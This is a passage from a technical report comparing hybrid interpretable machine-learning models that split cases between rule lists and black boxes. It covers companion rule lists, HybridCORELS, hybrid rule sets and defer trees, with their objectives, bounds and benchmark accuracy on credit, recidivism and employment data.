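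Jabbar Zare and colleagues note that this method can't guarantee the best list or enforce a chosen level of transparency. Repeated runs can also produce lists with quite different levels of transparency. Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that researchers can check a heuristic on small problems where they know the best solution. Pan and colleagues report no such check, so it is unclear how much better a companion could be.

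### Comparison with lists trained alone

A simpler way to make a companion is to train an ordinary rule list and put a black box beside it. Pan and colleagues tested whether their method improves on this. They used CORELS and SBRL (Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists), which looks for a list that is probable given the data and a prior preference about length. For each of eight datasets, they trained on 80% of the records and tested on the rest, and did this five times so that every record was tested once. These are the average AUTACs with a random forest as the black box:

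| Dataset | Records | CRL | CORELS | SBRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messidor (medical) | 1,151 | 0.688 | 0.682 | 0.669 |
| German (credit) | 1,000 | 0.749 | 0.736 | 0.742 |
| Adult (income) | 48,842 | 0.851 | 0.835 | 0.847 |
| Juvenile (delinquency) | 4,023 | 0.898 | 0.887 | 0.884 |
| Frisk (police stops) | 80,755 | 0.688 | 0.684 | 0.681 |
| Recidivism | 11,645 | 0.761 | 0.742 | 0.757 |
| Magic (physics) | 19,020 | 0.865 | 0.842 | 0.854 |
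| Coupon (offers) | 3,996 | 0.740 | 0.716 | 0.742 |

The CRL had the highest score on seven datasets, where it led the better of its rivals by 0.004 to 0.011. That is four to eleven fewer mistakes per thousand cases, averaged over all levels of transparency. SBRL was slightly ahead on the coupon data. With two kinds of boosted trees as the black box, the CRL again led on the same seven datasets and SBRL on coupons. Some of the leads are too small to mean much on their own. On Messidor, the CRL led by 0.006, but its score varied between the five tests with a standard deviation of 0.016.

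These results partly reflect the choice of measure. Pan and colleagues trained the CRL to maximise AUTAC, while CORELS minimises the errors of a complete list plus a penalty on length. The CORELS objective doesn't favour an order of rules that keeps accuracy high when a black box takes over partway down the list. A method should do better on the measure it was trained for, so the results mainly confirm that the search works. It is more impressive that the CRL was still about as accurate as standard decision trees when it decided every case.

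Pan and colleagues also tuned the methods differently. They chose the settings for CORELS and SBRL by their accuracy on the test data. This would normally inflate a method's results, but here it optimised accuracy at full transparency, not AUTAC. They stopped CORELS after at most 300,000 steps, so it may not have found its best lists. Because of memory limits, SBRL could use only one condition per rule on the juvenile, frisk and recidivism data. This restriction may explain part of the CRL's 0.014 lead over SBRL on the juvenile data, its second largest. On frisk and recidivism, the CRL leads SBRL by only 0.007 and 0.004.

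Pan and colleagues attribute the CRL's advantage to a training process that takes the black box into account. Their experiment can't establish this, because the CRL also has a different objective and search method. A better test would have used the same search but hidden the black box's predictions from it.

The black box's predictions may also have given the search little useful information. The paper implies that the black box and the companion learned from the same records. A random forest usually labels its own training cases almost perfectly, including ones it would get wrong if they were new. If that happened here, the black box would have looked nearly perfect on every group during training, and the search would mostly have ranked rules by their own accuracy because it could not detect where the black box was weak.

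Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, came closer to isolating the effect of taking the black box into account during training. They built trees in which some leaves make a prediction and others pass the case to a black box. One method grows an ordinary tree and only then decides which leaves should pass cases on. Another takes the black box's predictions into account at every split. A third also uses those predictions, but searches for the best complete tree. Schwartz and colleagues compared the methods by averaging each one's accuracy over all levels of transparency, much as AUTAC does.

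On 15 real datasets, the ordinary trees scored about 84.8, while the trees with black-box-aware splits and the complete search both scored about 85.4. When the trees had to decide at least 75% of cases without the black box, accuracy was 83.9% for the ordinary trees, 83.0% for those with black-box-aware splits, and 84.1% for the complete search. Schwartz and colleagues conclude that taking the black box into account while growing a tree brings no real advantage on these data.

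They could produce an advantage by constructing a dataset in which the black box was always right about one half of the cases and guessed on the other half. Both methods that took account of the black box clearly beat the ordinary trees on this dataset. This fits their theory that if a black box is about equally accurate everywhere, shaping the groups around it has limited benefit, because a designer can hand it any group that the tree handles badly.

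All three methods used the black box's record to decide which leaves to pass on. So a bank might get most of a CRL's benefit by training an ordinary interpretable model and working out which of its groups to offer explanations for first. This would be easier with a tree, whose leaves never overlap, than with a rule list, where moving a rule up or down changes which cases it covers.

### Users who stop at different points

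AUTAC is a good objective only if it resembles what users want, whatever its benefits on benchmarks. It gives equal weight to every level of transparency. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) showed that a similar area under a curve, for classifiers that can decline to answer, equals the expected performance when the share of cases to answer is chosen uniformly at random. In the same way, AUTAC is the expected accuracy for a user who is as likely to want 3% transparency as 50% or 97%.

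Two different lists can therefore have the same score. Suppose one list loses no accuracy up to 50% transparency, then falls steadily until it is six points down at 100%. Another is one point down at 50% and four points down at 100%. Both lose 1.5 points on average, so their AUTACs are equal. A bank that wants to explain half its decisions should choose the first list, while one that has to explain all of them should choose the second.

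Schwartz and colleagues also use an objective that is closer to how a person might actually decide. They put a price λ on each case that goes to the black box and minimise

error rate + λ × share of cases sent to the black box

For the user of a companion model, λ is how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation. They accept a rule whenever its gap is smaller than λ. With the juvenile list, a user who would give up two points uses only the first rule, one who would give up five uses two rules, and one who would give up ten uses three. Only a user willing to give up more than 19 points uses the fourth.

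If the accuracy users would give up for an explanation were spread evenly between zero and ten points, 37% of them would use one rule, 18% would use two, 45% would use three, and nobody would use all four. By contrast, about 84% of AUTAC's range represents a hypothetical user who accepts the first rule for some children and refuses it at random for others. But that rule is as accurate as the black box, so anyone who valued explanations at all would always accept it.

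Giving so much weight to low transparency does have a benefit. It steers the search toward a large first group of cases that can be explained without losing accuracy, which would suit almost any user. But AUTAC gives little weight to mistakes at high transparency, which would matter most to someone who wanted every case explained.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes a related measure with the same property. It scores classifiers that can decline to answer by their rate of undetected mistakes, averaged over all thresholds. Like AUTAC, it divides by the total number of cases, so a single confident mistake can't dominate the score early on, when the classifier answers very few cases. This doesn't make late mistakes count for more.

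### Users who choose case by case

So far, the user has chosen a depth and accepted every rule above it. A CRL also lets users switch between the rule and the black box from case to case, but AUTAC does not cover this. It assumes that people accept rules in order and that any choice within a rule's group is random.

Users are unlikely to choose at random. The second juvenile rule correctly classifies 66.0% of the boys it covers, but it might be much more or less accurate if a social worker applied it only to boys she was already worried about. Neither the 66.0% figure nor the AUTAC measures its accuracy for those boys.

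People may also want reasons most in unusual or difficult cases, which tend to come late in the list, where the rules are weakest. Someone who accepted only the fourth juvenile rule would get explanations for 2.6% of the children and lose 0.5 points of overall accuracy, although the curve that AUTAC measures shows no loss at 2.6% transparency.

The form of a CRL also doesn't determine whether the user sees both predictions before choosing, or only the rule and the two accuracies. This matters because, with two possible labels, the choice can change the outcome only when the predictions differ, in which case exactly one of them is right.

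Suppose the user sees both predictions, accepts the rule when they agree and takes the black box's answer when they don't. Every case then gets the black box's label, so no accuracy is lost, and the share of decisions with a rule attached equals the rate of agreement. From the published accuracies for the juvenile list, we can tell only that this rate is between about 77% and 99% over all the children. If it is near the top of that range, the user gets explanations for more children than the 83.7% whom the first rule covers.

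However, these explanations would be weaker. Schwartz and colleagues want an explanation to be sufficient, meaning that all cases with the same explanation get the same prediction. A hybrid model meets this condition because the rules determine which cases go to the black box. Under the policy just described, two boys could satisfy the same rule and get different predictions because the black box disagreed about one of them. The full reason for a decision would be "he satisfied the rule, and the black box agreed", and nobody can explain why the black box agreed. A milder form of this problem arises whenever the choice between the predictions depends on something other than the rules.

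Another user might know things that neither model does and try to work out which prediction is right. The fourth juvenile rule shows how much this could matter. If its figures come from 21 children, the rule was right about 11 of them and the black box about 15. Suppose the two disagreed on ten, with the black box right about seven and the rule about three. A user who always picked correctly would be right about 18 of the 21, and one who always picked wrongly about only eight, so choosing could give better or worse results than using either model alone.

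These two users need different companions. The one who accepts a rule only when the black box agrees is best served by rules that agree with it as often as possible. Training such rules would mean imitating the black box, which Pan and colleagues set out to avoid. The user with outside knowledge gains most from rules that are right where the black box is wrong, because the two then offer different predictions to choose between. AUTAC gives the same score to any two lists that cover the same groups with the same accuracy, whether they make their mistakes on the same cases as the black box or on different ones.

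## The case for fixing the division in advance

A bank that lets its loan officers choose between a rule and a black box can't know beforehand how many customers will get a reason or how accurate the decisions will be. With a hybrid model it can estimate both closely, because a fixed test assigns each case to the rule or the black box. The bank decides once what share of its decisions must come with a reason, and two customers with the same features always get the same prediction by the same method.

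Fixing the division in advance also makes the system easier to check. Ferry and colleagues suggest that experts could certify the rules for the cases they cover, and a committee could review the black box's decisions on the rest. If the rules decide 70% of cases, the committee has 300 decisions to review per thousand customers. With a companion model, it might have to review any of the thousand, because an officer could have chosen the black box's prediction for any of them.

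### Hybrid rule sets

In *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, Wang builds the fixed test from two unordered sets of rules. A case that satisfies any rule in the positive set gets the positive label. Otherwise, if it satisfies any rule in the negative set, it gets the negative label. The black box decides every case that satisfies no rule.

One such model predicts heart disease. Its first positive rule covers patients under 35 whose maximum heart rate is at least 178, and its second covers patients with high cholesterol and certain results on two heart tests. The only negative rule predicts no heart disease for patients over 40, unless they have one particular type of chest pain. If a patient satisfies both a positive and a negative rule, the model predicts heart disease, because the positive rules come first.

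Training minimises

share of cases misclassified + θ₁ × number of rules − θ₂ × transparency.

The weight θ₂ represents how much accuracy the designer would give up for explanations. If θ₂ is 0.02, the designer would give up to 0.6 percentage points of accuracy, minus θ₁ for each rule added, to have rules decide another 30% of cases.

The search starts with no rules, so the black box makes every prediction. Each step has a roughly equal chance of trying to remove a rule to shorten the model, add one to raise transparency, or correct a mistake. To correct a mistake, the search picks a misclassified case at random. If the black box misclassified it, the search adds a rule that covers the case and gives the right label. If a rule misclassified it, the search may remove that rule. Like the search for a companion rule list (CRL), this search sometimes accepts a worse model.

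A bound keeps the search away from very long models. The error can't be lower than 0 and transparency can't be higher than 1, so a model with R rules can never score below θ₁R − θ₂. Suppose θ₁ is 0.01, θ₂ is 0.1 and the best score so far is 0.10. Any model with more than 20 rules would score worse, so the search removes a rule whenever the model exceeds this length. Once the search finds a model that scores 0.05, the limit falls to 15.

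Wang also applied the method to medical crowdfunding, to predict which appeals would raise less than 10% of their target. The black box, a neural network, was 96% accurate but needed a week of daily data on each appeal, such as views and donations. Wang restricted the rules to facts available at launch, such as the target amount and text length. Seven rules decided 82% of appeals at launch, and overall accuracy was 77%. If the network was still 96% accurate on the remaining appeals, the rules were about 73% accurate on the ones they decided. That is a large loss of accuracy, but a family might accept it to be able to look for money elsewhere a week sooner.

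Unless one of its rules is misprinted, the published model also shows that the search can miss the best answer. One rule predicts failure for every appeal launched before the 18th of the month. Another predicts failure for appeals launched before the 6th that meet two further conditions, so the first rule already covers them. Removing the second rule would reduce the penalty on length without changing any prediction.

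### Hybrid linear models

A points system can replace rules. In *Hybrid Predictive Model*, Wang and Lin describe a version in which the interpretable part adds up weighted features and compares the total with two cut-offs. A bank might approve applicants with 70 points or more, refuse those with 40 or fewer, and leave everyone in between to the black box.

Training chooses the weights and cut-offs together. It penalises the gap between the cut-offs, because a narrower gap usually leaves fewer cases to the black box. For each training case, only one cut-off can change the hybrid's decision. If the black box would approve an applicant, the hybrid refuses them only if they score 40 or below. The upper cut-off has no effect, since the applicant gets a loan on either side of it. If the black box would refuse the applicant, only the upper cut-off can change the decision.

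Each case therefore adds a penalty that depends on one cut-off, and the total is convex, so a search can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. Searches for rule sets can. The linear method, however, approximates two quantities. It minimises a smooth penalty instead of the number of mistakes, and it uses the gap between the cut-offs to represent transparency, even though the same 30-point gap could contain a tenth of a bank's applicants or half of them.

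*Model-Agnostic Linear Competitors* (Rafique, Wang and Lin, 2019) extends the method to more than two classes. Each class has its own linear score. If the highest score exceeds every other by a required margin, the linear model predicts that class. Otherwise, the black box makes the prediction. With two classes, this reduces to a single score with two cut-offs.

Their main example uses a health survey of young children in nine Indian states. The model predicts one of five outcomes: no illness, diarrhoea or dysentery, acute respiratory infection, fever, or another illness. It used the linear scores for 77.7% of cases and was 66.4% accurate overall, compared with 66.0% for the random forest alone. One child first received animal or formula milk at 25 months, compared with an average of 4.3 months. This child's score for respiratory infection was far enough above the other four for the model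 to use it, and the prediction was correct.

The five scores use 26 weights in total. Rafique and colleagues also trained three decision trees on the same data. The trees had between 46 and 84 rules and were 62% to 63% accurate. The linear model is shorter, but fully explaining one of its predictions requires comparing five weighted sums, which is harder to present to a parent than a rule.

### Why a penalty gives poor control

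None of these methods lets a designer specify 70% transparency directly. The designer has to set a weight, train the model and see what transparency results. Ferry and colleagues tested this approach on hybrid rule sets, training repeatedly at each of 20 transparency weights spread over four orders of magnitude. Runs with the same weight differed so much that a higher weight often did not give higher transparency. On the Adult income data, transparency jumped from 0 to about 50% when the weight reached roughly 0.01.

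They also trained a CRL ten times on each of two datasets, changing only the random seed. A CRL's user can stop only after a whole rule, so the transparency level an organisation wants may not be available. In half the runs on the COMPAS data, a user who wanted at least 50% transparency had to go up to about 75%. In half the runs on the Adult data, a user who wanted 25% had to go up to 50%.

Ten runs give only a rough idea of how often this happens. A designer could also keep training until a list happened to have a step near the right level, but the choice of list would then depend partly on luck. Accepting a rule for only a random selection of its cases would give a level in between, but a bank that wants to treat identical customers identically can't do this.

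Even a perfect search would not make a penalty fully reliable. Schwartz and colleagues show that some of the best trade-offs are out of its reach. Suppose that these are a bank's best models at three levels:

| Share decided by rules | Overall error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 11.5% |
| 100% | 12.0% |

Explaining the first half of the decisions adds 1.5 points of error, and explaining the other half adds only 0.5. Any weight on transparency high enough to justify the first step also justifies the second. Training with a penalty therefore gives the bank a model that explains none of its decisions or all of them, but never half. The bank would need a model that explains half if the law required reasons for that share of its decisions.

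Schwartz and colleagues constructed datasets on which this problem lowers accuracy by almost 25 points, but it seems to matter much less in practice. When they chose which leaves of ordinary decision trees to pass to a black box, a penalty and a hard limit gave average scores within 0.3 points of each other. The better reason to prefer a hard limit is that an organisation can state it in advance and keep to it.

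### HybridCORELS

Ferry and colleagues require every rule list to meet a minimum level of transparency. Their method, HybridCORELS, extends CORELS, which finds the best complete rule list and can prove it is optimal.

CORELS arranges all possible lists in a tree. It starts from an empty list, and each branch adds one rule at the end. For COMPAS, Ferry and colleagues prepared 230 conditions, which can form about 12 million lists of three rules and 2.7 billion lists of four. CORELS avoids examining most of these by using a technique called branch and bound. For each partial list, it calculates a score that no longer version could beat:

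(mistakes so far + unavoidable mistakes still to come) / number of cases + λ × (number of rules + 1).

Rules added at the end can't undo earlier mistakes, because the earlier rules still cover those cases. The unavoidable mistakes come from noise. When records with identical features have different outcomes, every model gets some of them wrong. The formula adds 1 because any longer version has at least one more rule.

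Suppose there are 1,000 cases, λ is 0.01, and the best list so far scores 0.30 (lower is better). A list of two rules has made 200 mistakes, and 80 more are unavoidable among the cases it doesn't cover. Any extension has at least three rules, so it can't score below 0.28 + 0.03 = 0.31, and CORELS discards them all. With 230 conditions, this removes 228 lists of three rules, more than 51,000 lists of four, and everything longer. When no partial lists remain, the best list found so far is the best possible.

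HybridCORELS makes two main changes. The score now includes the black box's mistakes on the cases that the rules don't cover, and a list can become the new best only if its rules cover at least the required share of the training cases. Lists that cover too few cases stay in the search, because adding rules may bring them up to the minimum.

The bound remains valid after both changes. Of the black box's mistakes, it counts only the unavoidable ones, because a later rule might classify the other cases correctly. The new condition only excludes lists, so if no extension can score below 0.31, no extension that meets the condition can either. The condition may slow the search, because the best acceptable list often scores worse than the best list overall, and the search can then discard fewer partial lists by comparing them with it.

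One list that HybridCORELS found predicts whether people in Texas have a job. The black box is AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple models:

1. If the person is a woman in the oldest age group, predict not employed.
2. Otherwise, if the person is the householder's husband or wife and has no disability, predict employed.
3. Otherwise, if the person is in the oldest age group and was born a US national, predict not employed.
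4. Otherwise, if the person is the main householder and has no disability, predict employed.
5. Otherwise, use AdaBoost's prediction.

The four rules decided 73.0% of the test cases.

The list is guaranteed to be the best only among lists built from the prepared conditions, and only for the given black box and training data. Ferry and colleagues limited each search to an hour of computing, and a search that runs out of time returns a list that meets the minimum but may not be the best.

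The minimum share applies only to the training data, but in the experiments, transparency on new cases was very close to it. Some variation is inevitable. If the true share is 70%, the share among the next thousand customers will have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. A large change in the mix of customers could move the share much further, so the bank would have to keep measuring it.

### Training the rules before or after the black box

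The employment list above came from training the black box first and fitting the rules around it, as all the earlier methods do. This order suits an organisation that already has a black box. It also lets the rules correct the black box's mistakes, because the search can choose rules that correctly label training cases the black box got wrong.

Ferry and colleagues also propose the reverse order. HybridCORELS can learn the rules first and then train a black box to specialise in the cases the rules don't cover. In training, each of these cases counts e^α times as much as a case the rules cover. All cases count equally if α is 0, but the uncovered cases count 2.72 times as much if α is 1 and 7.39 times as much if α is 2.

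The covered cases stay in the training data because the uncovered cases may be too few to learn from. With 10,000 records and 95% transparency, only 500 remain for the black box, and a complex model trained on those alone would probably overfit, learning accidents of the data as if they were patterns. Setting α to 2 raises those 500 records' share of the total weight from 5% to 28%, and the black box can still learn general patterns from the other 9,500.

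When the rules are chosen first, the search has no information about where the black box will go wrong. Its score therefore counts the rules' mistakes plus those the black box would make if it made only unavoidable ones. An extra rule can never improve this score, so the search adds rules only to reach the required share, which keeps transparency very close to the minimum.

It matters that the search considers what it leaves to the black box. Ferry and colleagues also tried choosing rules purely for their own accuracy. These are the results for two employment models with about 80% transparency, trained on the same data. The accuracy of the rules follows from the other figures:

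| | Unavoidable mistakes counted | Only the rules' accuracy counted |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the rules | 74.1% | 74.5% |
| Accuracy of the black box on its cases | 71.9% | 60.4% |
| Overall accuracy | 73.7% | 71.7% |

Choosing rules for their own accuracy made them 0.4 points more accurate, but the black box became 11.5 points less accurate on the cases it handled. Those cases included most of the people with identical records but different outcomes.

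Ferry and colleagues measured the benefit of specialisation on three datasets, at five levels of transparency from 25% to 95%, with values of α from 0 to 10. When the black box was AdaBoost, an α of 2 improved its accuracy on new cases in 93.33% of experiments. The largest gain for any α was 2.27 points, on the employment data at 95% transparency. At that level the black box decides only one case in twenty, so overall accuracy rose by about 0.11 points, or roughly one more correct prediction per thousand people.

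At low transparency the gains were modest, because the black box's own cases already made up most of the training data. Specialisation helps most when the black box decides few cases, so it can't raise overall accuracy by much. Too much specialisation can also make the black box overfit, as happened on the Adult data with high values of α at very high transparency. Ferry and colleagues used an α of 1 when they compared their method with others.

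### A sweet spot for transparency

Ferry and colleagues also argue that a hybrid can be more accurate than its black box alone at some intermediate level of transparency, which they call a "sweet spot". They reason that a complex model can overfit, and that letting a simple model decide the easy cases reduces this risk.

They support this with a bound on how badly a hybrid can do on new cases. Let S be the number of possible interpretable models and K the much larger number of possible black boxes. Suppose we know which region the rules should decide, that it contains a share t of all cases, and that some combination of models makes no mistakes at all. Training picks a combination that makes no mistakes on n cases. The probability that its error rate on new cases exceeds ε is then at most

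K(t + (1 − t)e^(−ε))ⁿ + S(1 − t + te^(−ε))ⁿ − (K − 1)tⁿ − (S − 1)(1 − t)ⁿ.

The first term bounds the probability that a bad black box looks good in training by chance. A training case can reveal a bad black box only if it falls in the black box's region, which happens with probability 1 − t, so this term grows as transparency rises. The second term is the equivalent bound for the interpretable model, and it shrinks as transparency rises. The last two terms are small corrections unless t is very close to 0 or 1.

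The total is lowest at an intermediate level of transparency. A more complex black box lowers the best level of transparency because it needs more cases to learn from. Having more training cases raises it, because the black box can then learn enough from a smaller share of them.

Ferry and colleagues warn that the bound is loose and that its exact values shouldn't guide practice. The proof adds up the chances of failure for every possible model, which greatly overstates the total. The bound also depends on the true value of t, which an organisation can only estimate. No model makes zero mistakes on data as noisy as COMPAS.

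The curve's shape also comes partly from the proof. When t is 0, the formula gives a value above 1, which is useless as a limit on a probability, even though the system is then just a black box and a standard bound would apply. When t is close to 0, the formula allows for bad rules as if they could affect every case, although rules that decide 1% of cases can add at most one percentage point to the error rate. The same happens at the other end of the curve. The bound would therefore be lowest in the middle even if hybrids were never more accurate than their black boxes.

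The experiments are better evidence. On COMPAS, hybrids whose rules were trained first were consistently more accurate than the black box alone at some intermediate level of transparency. One applied three rules on age and prior crimes before a random forest. The rules decided 42.7% of cases, and overall accuracy was 68.1%, higher than the forest's alone. But hybrids beat the black box mainly with rules-first training, and on only one of the three datasets. Noise, which makes complex models do worse on new cases, seems a more likely cause than anything in the bound.

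### Guarantees on coverage and mistakes

HybridCORELS can take a long time to prove that a list is the best. In *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy*, Frost, Lipton and colleagues (2024) use a faster method and prove a limit on how far its result can be from the best. Their term "coverage" means the same as "transparency" in this report.

The algorithm builds the list one rule at a time. At each step, it picks the rule with the lowest error rate among those that cover a minimum number of the remaining cases, then sets aside the cases that rule covers. Once the rules cover a target share of all cases, it stops and leaves the rest to the black box.

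Suppose that some ideal list has k rules, covers a share c of the cases, and is wrong about a share b of those it covers. Choose two numbers α and β, with 0 < α < β < 1. Set the minimum size of a rule to αc/k of all cases and the target share to (1 − β)c. The algorithm's list then has

- at most k/α rules,
- coverage of at least (1 − β)c, and
- mistakes on at most b/(β − α) of the cases it covers.

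When α is ¼ and β is ½, the list has at most four times as many rules as the ideal list, at least half its coverage, and at most four times its rate of mistakes.

To see why, suppose the ideal list has three rules, covers 600 of 1,000 cases and makes 30 mistakes, a rate of 5%. With the same α and β, the algorithm considers only rules that cover at least 50 remaining cases, and stops when it has covered 300. Until then, at least 300 of the ideal list's 600 cases remain. Any ideal rules that each cover fewer than 50 of these together cover fewer than 150, so the other ideal rules cover at least 150, with no more than 30 mistakes. At least one of those rules has a mistake rate of 20% or less, and the algorithm always picks a rule that is at least as good.

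The proof requires the candidates to include combinations such as "rule 2 applies and rule 1 does not", because a later rule in the ideal list covers only the cases that earlier rules left uncovered. The conditions in the final list may therefore be longer than those in the ideal list.

These guarantees are weak. A bank that could have had 5% mistakes on 60% of its cases is guaranteed no more than 20% mistakes on at least 30% of them. Changing α and β can tighten one guarantee, but only by loosening another. With α at 0.1 and β at 0.9, the limit on mistakes falls to 6.25%, but the guaranteed coverage falls to 6% and the list may have up to 30 rules.

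The theorem also limits only the rules' mistakes, not those of the whole system. The algorithm chooses rules without using the black box's predictions, so a rule may take over cases on which the black box would do much better. Frost and colleagues handle this in their experiments by keeping as many rules as they can without raising the overall error on validation data more than half a point above the black box's. The share of new cases that the rules decided ranged from 12.4% on a heart-disease dataset to 99.9% on a recidivism dataset. An organisation can fix either the share of explained decisions or the accuracy it is willing to lose, but its data determine the other.

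Frost and colleagues also prove that, with enough records, coverage and mistakes on new cases will be close to those in training. Their formula requires about 960,000 records to guarantee a difference of less than five points with 95% probability for a list of four rules chosen from 300 candidates and covering at least half the cases. The number is so large because the guarantee has to hold for every list the algorithm might return. A bank that has already chosen its list can test it on about 740 new cases and know its coverage to the same precision.

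Their method has a useful special case for organisations that only need to explain unfavourable decisions. If every rule in the list predicts refusal, the order of the rules doesn't matter. An applicant who satisfies the third rule would be refused whether or not the first two applied, so a bank can give that rule as the complete reason. It can also tell applicants about every rule they satisfied, such as low income and high use of existing credit. But applicants whom the black box refuses still get no reason, and Frost and colleagues accept that hybrids may be unsuitable where regulators require an explanation for everyone.

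### What a fixed division gives up

A fixed division can't take account of anything that isn't in the data. If the bank in the credit example stops at two rules and a customer covered by neither appeals, the loan officer has no rule to offer, even if the officer and the customer would both accept a less accurate prediction that came with one. An officer who doubts a rule in a particular case also can't use the black box's prediction instead.

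The division imposes one trade-off on everyone, and it is also partly arbitrary. Jabbar Zare and colleagues point out that hybrids that perform almost equally well can explain different cases, so whether a particular customer gets a reason may depend on which of these models the bank happened to train.

### Offering the division as a setting

An organisation could recover some of this flexibility by training several hybrids and offering them as settings. Wang expected users to pick a point on the curve of accuracy against transparency, and Rafique and colleagues recommend one near where accuracy starts to fall sharply. Ferry and colleagues trained HybridCORELS with twelve minimum transparency levels, from 10% to 97.5%. A bank could let each branch manager choose among a few such models. The choice would apply to every customer until the manager changed it, so a branch would still treat identical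 customers identically, and the bank could publish the transparency and accuracy of each setting.

However, HybridCORELS optimises a separate rule list for each setting. A manager who raised the share of cases decided by rules from 50% to 70% might change the reason, or even the decision, for customers whose cases the rules already decided. If the bank trains the rules first, each setting also needs its own black box. A companion rule list (CRL) avoids both problems, because a user who goes further down the list keeps all the earlier rules and the same black box.

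Decision trees can offer something similar if the bank keeps one tree and changes only which leaves pass cases to the black box. Each leaf keeps its label at every setting, so the tree gives a customer the same decision whenever it decides their case. But if the bank sets a hard limit on the share of cases passed on, some customers can still lose their explanations when a manager lowers the limit to get more explanations overall. Suppose the black box would improve overall accuracy by 3 points if used on a leaf with 30% of cases, by 1.5 points on a leaf with 20%, and not at all on any other leaf. With a limit of 30%, the best choice is to pass on the larger leaf. If the limit falls to 20%, only the smaller of the two fits, and its customers lose the explanations they had before.

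Adding a penalty for each case sent to the black box avoids this. As the penalty rises, cases in the smaller leaf return to the tree first, because the black box improves accuracy less per case there, and cases in the larger leaf follow. Nobody loses an explanation as the penalty rises. But the bank can then offer only 50%, 70% or 100% transparency, so a manager who needs 80% has to accept 100%.

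## How much accuracy an explained prediction costs

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. But Ferry and colleagues point out that researchers can use hybrid models to measure it, by raising the share of cases that rules decide and checking how accuracy changes.

### Four methods on three datasets

Ferry and colleagues compared companion rule lists (CRL) with Wang's hybrid rule sets and two versions of HybridCORELS, one that trains the black box first and one that learns the rules first. The models predicted reoffending among 6,150 defendants in the COMPAS data, incomes above $50,000 among 48,842 people in the Adult data, and employment among 203,358 Texans. All four methods chose from the same 230 to 300 candidate rules, so none had the advantage of better candidates. The researchers tested each method with random forests, AdaBoost and gradient-boosted trees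 as the black box.

Ferry's team trained the models on 60% of each dataset and used another 20% to pick the ones with the best trade-offs between accuracy and transparency. They measured both on the remaining 20%, because models picked for a high score on one set of cases usually do slightly worse on new ones. They repeated the whole process for five random splits.

With all three kinds of black box, HybridCORELS could let rules decide about 70% of cases on the Adult and employment data and still be as accurate as the black box alone. COMPAS was the dataset where rules-first hybrids could be more accurate than their own black box.

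HybridCORELS did at least as well as the other two methods almost everywhere. The exception was the rules-first version on the employment data, which fell behind when rules decided more than 85% of cases. But the differences could be small, as in these models, which all used the same split of the employment data and AdaBoost as the black box:

| Method | Rules | Decided by rules | Overall accuracy |
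|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid rule set | 2 | 64.3% | 72.8% |
| CRL | 5 | 75.8% | 73.7% |
| HybridCORELS, black box first | 4 | 73.0% | 73.7% |
| HybridCORELS, rules first | 6 | 70.1% | 74.0% |

Ferry and colleagues selected these examples for their accuracy on the test cases, so the figures make the models look slightly more accurate than they are. The CRL contains the same four rules as the black-box-first HybridCORELS list, in a different order, plus one about people with cognitive difficulties. On this dataset, at least, CRL's random search found much the same rules as a method designed to find the optimum.

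### Trees that pass cases on

Three datasets are too few to show what usually happens. Heile and colleagues tested a new kind of hybrid, built from decision trees, on 25 datasets. Each leaf of a *defer tree* either predicts a label or passes its cases on. In a *multistage defer tree*, each tree passes the cases it doesn't label to the next tree, and a black box predicts the labels of any cases the last tree passes on.

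To train one tree, they look for a low value of

τ × number of splits + number of mistakes + η × number of cases passed on,

where the mistakes include those the black box makes on the cases it receives. Suppose a leaf holds 100 loan applicants. Predicting that all of them will repay gives 20 mistakes, and the black box would make 8. If η is 0.1, passing them on counts as 8 + 10 = 18, so the leaf passes them on. If η is 0.15, it counts as 23, and the leaf keeps its label.

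Splitting the leaf further is not worth the added size. Heile and colleagues prove that if the best possible tree passes on the n cases in a leaf, any subtree that matched the black box there would need at least 1 + ηn/τ leaves. With η at 0.1 and τ at 2, that is six leaves for the 100 applicants. A second tree can still be worthwhile, because all the leaves that pass cases on share it, so its size counts only once.

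The full procedure works as follows:

1. Train a black box on all the cases, then fit a defer tree that can pass cases to it.
2. Give each case a new weight, which is 1 if the tree passed it on and usually less if the tree decided it.
3. Train a new black box with these weights, and fit another defer tree.
4. Repeat until no cases are left, the number passed on stops falling, or there are six trees.

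A case that the trees have already decided gets the weight

(1 − μ)(1 + d)^(−γ),

where d is its distance from the nearest region that the trees pass on. Distance depends on rank, so moving from the 30th to the 50th percentile of age counts as 0.2. If μ is 0.2 and γ is 2, a case at a distance of 0.1 has a weight of 0.66 and one at a distance of 1 has a weight of 0.2. HybridCORELS also gives extra weight to the cases its black box will decide, but it treats all the others alike. Here, the cases most similar to the difficult ones count for more, which gives the later models more relevant data to learn from.

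The finished chain can be rewritten as a rule list, with one rule for each leaf that predicts a label. A three-stage model for detecting phishing websites becomes nine rules, five from the first tree and two from each of the others. No rule has more conditions than its tree has levels.

Even after it is specialised, the black box at the end is far too complicated to follow. On the phishing data, it still checks an average of about 2,600 conditions per case, down from about 4,100.

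### Results on 25 datasets

Heile and colleagues compared their hybrids with XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree system, and with a single carefully optimised tree that decides every case. The table gives accuracy on some of the datasets when the hybrid could pass on no more than 25% of cases:

| Dataset | Single tree | Hybrid | XGBoost | Share the hybrid passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 67.25% | 66.93% | 67.57% | 12.3% |
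| FICO (credit) | 70.52% | 70.56% | 71.16% | 6.0% |
| Adult (income) | 85.98% | 86.67% | 87.01% | 22.2% |
| California (house prices) | 88.93% | 90.99% | 91.01% | 21.1% |
| Phishing | 95.28% | 97.28% | 97.33% | 18.7% |
| Wine (quality) | 83.40% | 87.88% | 88.64% | 19.8% |
| Rl (a benchmark dataset) | 76.14% | 79.68% | 82.78% | 14.4% |

On 12 of the 25 datasets, the single tree was more accurate than XGBoost or less than one percentage point behind, which supports Rudin's position. These 12 include COMPAS and FICO, two of Rudin's examples. On eight others the tree was more than two points behind, including Rl, where the gap was 6.6 points. The trees could have up to ten levels, so a short rule list might do worse.

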